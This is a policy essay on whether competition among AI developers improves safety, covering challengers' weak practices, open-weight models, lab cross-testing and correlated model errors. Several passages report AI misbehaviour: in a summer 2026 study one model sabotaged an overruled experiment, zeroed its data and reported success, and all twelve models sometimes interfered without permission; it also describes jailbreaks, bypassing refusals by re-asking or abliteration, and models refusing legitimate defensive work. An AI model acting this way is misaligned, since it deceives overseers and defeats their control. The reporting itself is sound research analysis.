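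As of early December, no rival appears to have matched Anthropic's pretraining delay or its 14-day wait. OpenAI responded to the announcement by stating principles and pointing to its own pause that summer. Anthropic's delay had been public for only a few days, so a rival could still follow. But a company that starts a large training run while Anthropic waits could gain up to six weeks on it, and neither the July statement nor later proposals give that company a reason to hold back.

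## Why challengers and new entrants skip safety practices

The companies trailing a leading developer have the most to gain when it slows down. These challengers, some of them new to the market, also have weaker reasons to follow the leaders' safety practices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, and the three that failed were all challengers: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

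Challengers' scores have mostly moved further from the leaders' since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier. If competition were improving challengers' safety practices, the gap should be narrowing. Both editions use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
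| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 |

The top three lost about 0.04 points on average, while Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek lost about 0.35. Only Meta improved. Between the editions, the institute added two measures, on major incidents and military use, which may explain part of the change.

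### What a challenger gains by skipping safety

A challenger usually has less reputation to lose, so the risk of being caught skipping safety practices restrains it less. It also has less time for testing. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. A month later, the Chinese rival Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did better on hacking tests. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for two more weeks of testing, its lead would have lasted 16 days instead of 30.

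Safety work also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, because much of it costs the same whatever the company's size. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A testing and monitoring programme costing $20 million a year would have taken 19% of that, compared with about 0.04% of the $47 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by June 2026.

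Challengers can also sell what the leaders refuse to provide. A researcher blocked by Anthropic's biology filter has a reason to try another model, and a company with few customers will want the business. xAI marketed Grok as less censored than its rivals and gave its image generator a "spicy" setting. New garages in New York also responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

Challengers can use safety techniques that the leaders paid to develop and then published, which ought to help. But they can also take only the published ideas that make models more capable. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, has a similar effect because it copies some of the original model's skill without the filters and monitoring around it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable.

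The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying answers from Anthropic's models could explain why K3 is much weaker at hacking than at general work. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so there would have been few hacking answers to copy. If so, the filters also limited a competitor's model, whether or not the competitor cared about safety. But the effect may not last, because a challenger can train hacking skills itself, as Z.ai soon did.

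Finally, laws often require less of small developers. California's SB 53 applies its main requirements only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would not pass $500 million until 2028. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do, though there are good reasons to spare start-ups the paperwork.

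### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already well ahead. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although its main rivals usually published one with a major model. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. About six weeks later xAI published a model card, which describes a model and its test results, and the weakened final version of its risk framework. Peer pressure may have led xAI to publish the documents sooner, but it evidently did not make the rules stricter.

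Around the start of 2026, users of X, the social network that had merged with xAI, used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. X first restricted image editing to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in photographs.

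Grok did not visibly lose users. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that monthly users of Grok's features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to about 117 million on 31 March, a 31% increase in the quarter of the scandal. Growth might have been faster without the scandal, and many people use Grok only because it is built into X. Still, xAI has little reason to think from these figures that its customers minded, and a count of users doesn't include complaints from the victims, who were mostly other people.

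Public authorities have pressed harder, though slowly. On 1 December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state alleges Grok made sexual images of real children living there and the company ignored staff warnings. In June, a former engineer had also sued, claiming that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

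These accusations, which a court may reject, fit what outsiders could see. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, no published tests of whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

SpaceX also skipped a hearing on AI safety that New York's city council held on 5 October, despite a subpoena. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all sent representatives, but their example was not enough to get SpaceX to attend. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to appear after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

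The evidence from business buyers is mixed. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September with test results in legal work and chip design, which suggests that it wants corporate customers. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company also advertised new safeguards. SpaceX said the model had set records on two tests of blocking malicious biology and hacking requests. The company once marketed Grok as permissive, but it now thinks that refusals help its sales, or at least its standing with governments. But the Pentagon was testing Grok as a replacement for Claude within months of the scandal.

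### How safe the Chinese models are

China's leading developers mostly release open-weight models, and they publish much more about what the models can do than about how safe they are. Z.ai's page for its August 2026 model, *GLM-5.3*, lists results on sixteen tests of ability and none on safeguards. The notes explain how Z.ai stopped the model from cheating on several of the tests, so the company can evidently test its models carefully when it chooses to.

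Outsiders have filled some of the gap. In September 2025, the US government agency NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated institute, had tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai that July. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT did not name the models in most of its results, so customers could not use those results to choose a safer model.

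GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese models. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 malicious hacking questions, even with a jailbreak, and that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it while it worked as an agent. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without openly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

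Z.ai did best at resisting hijacking, which threatens the customer's own email and files, and worse on safeguards that protect other people. One would expect this from a company that responds mainly to its customers.

CAISI also tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to CAISI (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot had apparently begun to restrict this kind of help by October, judging by a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

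The American government has an interest in finding fault with Chinese competitors, but British testers reached similar conclusions, and Chinese testers' findings were not much more favorable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* adds that Chinese tests tend to focus on whether a model obeys domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A Chinese company can therefore work hard to meet its government's definition of safety and still do badly on a foreign test.

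### China's promises and rules

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreigners not to assume that such pledges reflect their own worries. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments the following year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The article also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The most thorough Chinese safety framework at that time came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which is under less commercial pressure than these companies.

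The Chinese government has more influence over Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek than any competitor does. The Future of Life Institute attributed these companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. It described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

The Chinese government is now paying more attention to frontier risks. In September 2026 its AI standards committee issued a third version of its safety framework, and its AI regulator warned about loss of control and biological risks. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to developers in July about licences and export limits that might cover open-weight models. China had new export controls by late October, but Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight".

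The Chinese government also gains from open release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and make China look generous beside American companies that keep even old models closed. The article infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce different rules for different levels of danger. If it does, Chinese developers could become more cautious without any influence from Anthropic.

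### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, add a filter when somebody finds a new jailbreak, and withdraw the model. It loses these options once anyone can download the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

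Training a model to refuse dangerous requests before release helps only a little. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply, or use a technique called abliteration, which finds the internal activity associated with refusing and removes it. Often neither is necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro also cost far less to run, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

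Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows what precautions a careful open-weight developer can still take. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing and may well have been copied from it. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were released.

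Open release also has large benefits, some of them for safety. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending anyone its data, which would have avoided the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule. The developer can't change or withdraw a model that a business relies on. Researchers can study the weights directly, as some of AISI's staff do.

Z.ai's models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate. The leading American models had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, and it offers free scans to open-source maintainers.

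Moonshot had a more practical reason to share its model. According to Scientific American, it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. If it released the weights, other companies could run the model for the customers it had to turn away. A company in that position would give up much of its market by keeping its model closed.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case whether to release a model's weights, and releasing them only when there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks enough. This seems sensible for a model that writes poetry or code. It is much harder to apply to hacking, because the ability to find software flaws helps attackers as well as the software's owners.

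### What a three-month lag does to a leader's restraint

A leading developer's caution gains time only until someone releases an equally capable model without the safeguards. Estimates of that time vary with what people measure. AISI and CAISI run their own tests. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated the lag in hacking ability for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used general benchmark scores for *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Digital Watch reported CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

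| Open-weight models | Ability measured | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
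| Leading models, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months | Raschka |

Three months is probably too short an estimate for the most dangerous abilities. Open-weight models tend to do best on well-known public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. The leaders also have stronger models that they have not released.

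Even so, a three-month lead leaves a company little time to delay for safety. If each day of waiting shortens the lead by a day, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period uses up about 15% of a three-month lead, and its six-week pretraining delay uses up 46%. A 90-day wait would use up nearly all of it. These figures are upper limits, because a company that delays one activity continues with others. But they show why a leader might accept a two-week wait on its own and insist on a law for anything longer.

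Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, while CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The two groups ran the test differently, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic's nine weeks of caution covered a large part of the time before anyone could download a similar model.

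Delaying a release achieves more if challengers are copying the leader than if they are working independently. If they learn mainly from the leader's released models, holding a model back delays them too, and the public gets the full benefit of the delay. If they make progress on their own, the delay only shortens the period in which the best available model has safeguards. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected" during its own training, which suggests at least some progress is independent.

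Jack Clark made a similar point in *Import AI 465* (2026) about the narrowing gap between the frontier that companies can control and the one they can't. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his point is partly an argument for restricting his competitors. But AISI draws much the same conclusion and advises defenders to use the gap to prepare.

### Companies that promised a policy and newer entrants

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and publishing a safety framework was the easiest part to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not done so:

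- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), from China
- Mistral, from France
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve had published policies.

The list has hardly shortened since. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Mistral or Z.ai, or at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, so it may have given regulators a framework that the public can't read. Z.ai's lack of a framework matters a great deal, unlike that of 01.AI and Inflection, which seem to have stopped trying to build frontier models.

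Newer Western companies have made fewer safety commitments. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, and Reflection AI, which wants to build American open-weight models, did not sign the Seoul commitments, and METR lists no safety policy from either. Neither has been a leading developer long enough to judge, and the lack of a listed policy is weak evidence of how a company tests its models.

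Amazon makes Ergo, which Raschka ranked as the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the closed frontier. Amazon is a challenger only in models. It has a published safety framework, huge cloud customers and a great deal to lose in court. If challengers are careless because they are small and have weak reputations, Amazon should behave more like a leader. However, its framework does not change what happens to Ergo after release, because Amazon, like Z.ai, cannot recall an open-weight model.

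### Unable or unwilling

Some challengers lack the resources to do what the leaders do. A company with a few hundred staff can't spare 150 engineers for security, as Anthropic did, and one short of computing power can't use a fifth more of it for monitoring. Cheaper tools, shared testing centres and published techniques would help these companies. METR has already written an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier.

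Lack of money is a weaker excuse for skipping safety practices that cost little. Even Magic, a small start-up, wrote a scaling policy. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could presumably raise the money for a safety team. SpaceX has even less excuse. A company that could easily publish its safety results and doesn't is probably unwilling, and offering it free techniques won't change that.

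Some pressures push challengers towards caution. As they win business customers, carelessness puts more contracts at risk, and insurers and courts can make it more expensive. Governments can also set conditions when they buy. NIST says CAISI has agreed to help the federal purchasing agency evaluate AI before agencies adopt it. But government contracts can also reward less caution, as when the Pentagon replaced a supplier that insisted on limits.

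Several challengers have moved towards the leaders' practices. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report catastrophic risks. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance set up a safety department in 2026, and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Rivalry probably explains little of this, because Meta faced legal deadlines and Z.ai was releasing a model that had surprised its developers. But the leaders had already shown how to stage a release, and Z.ai followed only four months later.

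The leaders have also weakened the example they set. Google took about three weeks to publish a model card after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, a shorter delay than xAI's but the same kind of lapse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the leaders' retreat from their pause commitments had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A challenger deciding in 2026 whether to promise a pause could see that none of the four best-rated companies had kept that promise in its original form.

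## Many developers as a source of diversity and mutual checks

Each new developer might skip a safety practice, but it might also try a different method or notice a rival's mistake. Some defenders of competition think these benefits make having many developers safer than having a few. Unlike the race-to-the-top argument, theirs doesn't depend on companies copying one another.

### The case for many developers

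Sam Altman and Elon Musk argued for many developers when they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against AI misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had far more power than everyone else. Altman thought many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain the few who want to do harm.

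Supporters also see variety as a hedge. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so depending on one company's method would be risky. Rivals also have a commercial motive to look for faults that a developer would rather not find in its own product.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was sympathetic to this argument because he distrusts concentrated power, but he feared that a balance among many AIs would be unstable. Ethereum's developers had tried to stop any one program from running more than half of their network, and the leading program's share had fallen from over 70% to under 45%. That took deliberate effort, and Buterin pointed out that many markets drift towards monopoly if left alone.

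Musk returned to the argument in July 2026, when he proposed that leading developers get a week or two to examine one another's new models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had reported. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. His own company, xAI, had one of the worst safety grades in the industry and didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, shared information about threats but didn't show one another their unreleased models.

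### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

The best test of mutual checking so far took place in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, then published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards around their models that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

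The two companies' models had different weaknesses. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In one test, Opus 4 recognised a trick for extracting a password and reasoned that it should not comply, but still revealed the password.

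OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did best. Reasoning before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with it.

Anthropic's results for OpenAI's models were fairly favorable. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

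It is less clear that either company learned much. OpenAI wrote that the faults Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It valued Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", because they covered situations its own tests neglected. The exercise also revealed that OpenAI's automatic grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test. Once OpenAI allowed for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3.

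OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. In one set of tests, for example, the company replayed to Claude prompts that people wrote while attacking OpenAI's models. A model can do well on attacks designed for another model and still have weaknesses of its own.

The more serious limit was that the companies tested only models that were already on sale, and both had released newer ones by the time they published the results. A check like this can help a developer improve its next model, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous release. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which is partly why both companies later turned to embedded evaluators.

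### Why the companies have not repeated it

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have repeated the exercise as of early December 2026. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to agreeing on a second round. According to a Chinese summary of the report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a legally binding agreement would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data. So even this deal would not have allowed the pre-release checks that Musk wanted.

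*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies' talks about testing each other's models reached the contract stage before they were abandoned for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could train its own model on the answers. If a tester warns a rival in writing about a model and the rival releases it anyway, the warning also becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. A company can avoid creating that evidence by refusing the tests, so Ehsan expects testing to be unstable unless a rule makes every company take part.

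Ehsan was writing for investors and didn't know why the deal failed, but the reasoning is plausible. Another weakness of Musk's version is that a company could exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch. Two leading companies that approve each other's models might also both be too lenient, because each knows the other will be reviewing its models next.

Musk addressed some of this at a conference in September, according to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. He compared a developer to an author who no longer notices the errors in a manuscript. He thought records of each tester's requests would reveal any attempt to copy a model, and he wanted companies to publish their safety tests for others to use.

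The leading companies do cooperate in less demanding ways. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no need for the antitrust waiver Amodei had requested. But two senators had proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats.

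Disclosure has arguably worked better than formal testing. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. This didn't require a contract or outside access to Claude.

### Testing a rival without its permission

Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it, so companies don't always need an agreement to test each other's models. Anthropic has published tests of several developers' models since 2025. It has also released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models.

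*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot in simulated workplaces. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations. In one scenario, run 20 times with each of twelve models, the model had objected to an experiment at an AI company and the project's leader had overruled it.

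Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

Supporters of having many developers would hope to see this result. One company's model had a serious fault, most of its rivals' models didn't, and researchers, some of them from a rival, exposed it. But all twelve models sometimes interfered without permission and told the team about it, each in two to 13 of its 20 runs. Customers could avoid the covert sabotage by choosing another model, but choosing any of the twelve would not have ruled out unauthorised interference.

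Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results. They refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have failed a different version. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Anthropic has an interest in publicising a competitor's faults, although the researchers published every transcript, which makes a misleading account easier to detect.

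### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Variety protects people only if models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers that hundreds of models had already given to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same answer.

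| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some overlap is natural, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as one would expect. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm questions, sharing a developer raised the overlap by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about five.

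Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer second chances than 20 independent employers would give.

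Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more careful measure. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If they are instead right or wrong together on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than expected by chance. The full version of the measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

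Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

They also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. A developer that uses a rival's model as a judge may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

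Both studies used fairly old models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and mistakes in an exam are not the same as dangerous behaviour. Models seem to differ more when a question involves values. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had distinct priorities across more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between principles. In the 2025 cross-tests, Claude likewise refused to answer where OpenAI's models guessed.

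Newer research still finds that different models often make the same mistakes on practical tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In another test, *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), models from three leading companies received a picture of camphor, which is poisonous, and a question in Tamil asking whether it was safe to eat. All three mistook it for sugar.

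*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These correlations need cautious interpretation because they partly reflect how unpredictable the events were. When something surprising happens, even good forecasters who work separately are wrong in the same direction.

### Why the models resemble one another

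Common training data is probably the main reason different developers' models make similar mistakes. Every large developer trains on much of the public internet, so a mistake or gap there can affect all their models. Developers also use similar designs and methods for turning a raw model into a helpful assistant. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that an unusual internal design might not be enough to restore variety.

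Distillation makes the problem worse because the new model can learn the original's mistakes along with its skills. Some similarities have no known explanation. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the American company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though they knew of no public connection between the two.

A model trained on another model's output can also pick up faults that nobody can see in that output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model can become misaligned by training on harmless-looking reasoning from a misaligned model. This seems to happen only when both models are built on the same base model, so the danger is greater within one company, or among companies that build on the same open-weight model, than between OpenAI and Anthropic.

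For these reasons, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies can overstate how varied their models are. A successful race to the top adds to the problem, because if every developer adopts the best available test, they all miss whatever that test misses. Sharing safety tools is still worthwhile, since a weak developer gains more from a good test than the industry loses in variety. But some companies should keep developing their own tests.

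### Five developers compared with one

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether rivals' checks are independent. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. With one developer the total risk is 2%. With five, and no checks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Suppose that four rivals check each developer, that each rival catches 30% of dangerous faults, and that the developer fixes whatever they catch. If the rivals' successes are independent, the chance that all four miss a fault is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Each developer's risk falls to 0.48% and the total to 2.4%. If all four catch the same 30%, three of them add nothing, so each developer's risk falls only to 1.4% and the total to 6.8%.

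| Arrangement | Risk from each developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, no checks | 2% | 2% |
| Five developers, no checks | 2% | 9.6% |
| Five developers, rivals catch different faults | 0.48% | 2.4% |
| Five developers, rivals catch the same faults | 1.4% | 6.8% |

Even with independent checks, five developers are not quite as safe as one. To be as safe, each rival would have to catch about 33% of faults if the checks were independent, or about 80% if all rivals caught the same faults. With independent checks, a sixth developer would lower the total risk to 2% and a seventh to 1.6%, because each newcomer also checks everyone else. If rivals share their blind spots, adding developers would raise the total risk, to 9.4% with seven.

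Real checks fall somewhere in between, and the research on errors suggests they are far from independent. Developers may also ignore warnings. If they act on only half, the total with independent checks rises from 2.4% to 6%. No developer currently lets four rivals examine its models before release, so the unchecked figure is the closest to current practice, although outside evaluators and governments do some of this checking.

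If the same fault would make all five models fail in the same circumstances, the five companies share a single risk, and the total in this calculation falls back towards 2%. But rivals would then be unlikely to notice the fault in advance, and nobody would have a safe model to switch to afterwards.

The 2% figure is doubtful because competition could raise or lower it. A developer with no rivals can wait for its safety research, while five companies racing one another may take shortcuts on safety, raising the risk from each. But a lone developer might also become complacent. Its customers couldn't leave and its researchers couldn't join a competitor, so the pressures behind the race to the top would disappear. If its risk rose from 2% to 2.5%, it would be more dangerous than the five developers with independent checks.

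The calculation also leaves out the risk of concentrated power. A company that controlled the only very capable AI, or a government that seized it, might dictate terms to everyone else. A lone developer loses its advantage over five independently checked developers if this risk adds 0.4 percentage points to the danger, and over five with shared blind spots if it adds 4.8. People who fear tyranny more than accidents can therefore reasonably prefer many developers even if they accept every other number here.

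Governments could still abuse AI even with several developers. In the Pentagon dispute, having several developers made Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons easier to get around.

### Which harms favour many developers, and which favour few

The effect of the number of developers depends on the harm, mainly on whether one good model is enough to solve the problem or one bad model is enough to cause it.

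| Harm | Safer with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers or poor service | Many | Customers can compare models and leave |
| Political bias or unfair rejection | Many, if their models differ | People can get a second opinion |
| Abuse of power by a developer | Many | Others can expose or resist it |
| Help with biological weapons | Few | Attackers choose the weakest safeguards |
| Theft of a dangerous model | Few | Thieves have fewer places to attack |
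| Loss of control over a model | Few, unless checks are good and independent | One failure may be enough |

Having many developers also helps in the search for better safety methods, because only one has to find a good technique and the others can use it once it is public. Variety can help in an emergency too, as when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after the July attack.

The case for having few developers is strongest where a single mistake could kill a great many people. Rivals can warn a company that its biology filter is weak, but they can't make the company fix it.

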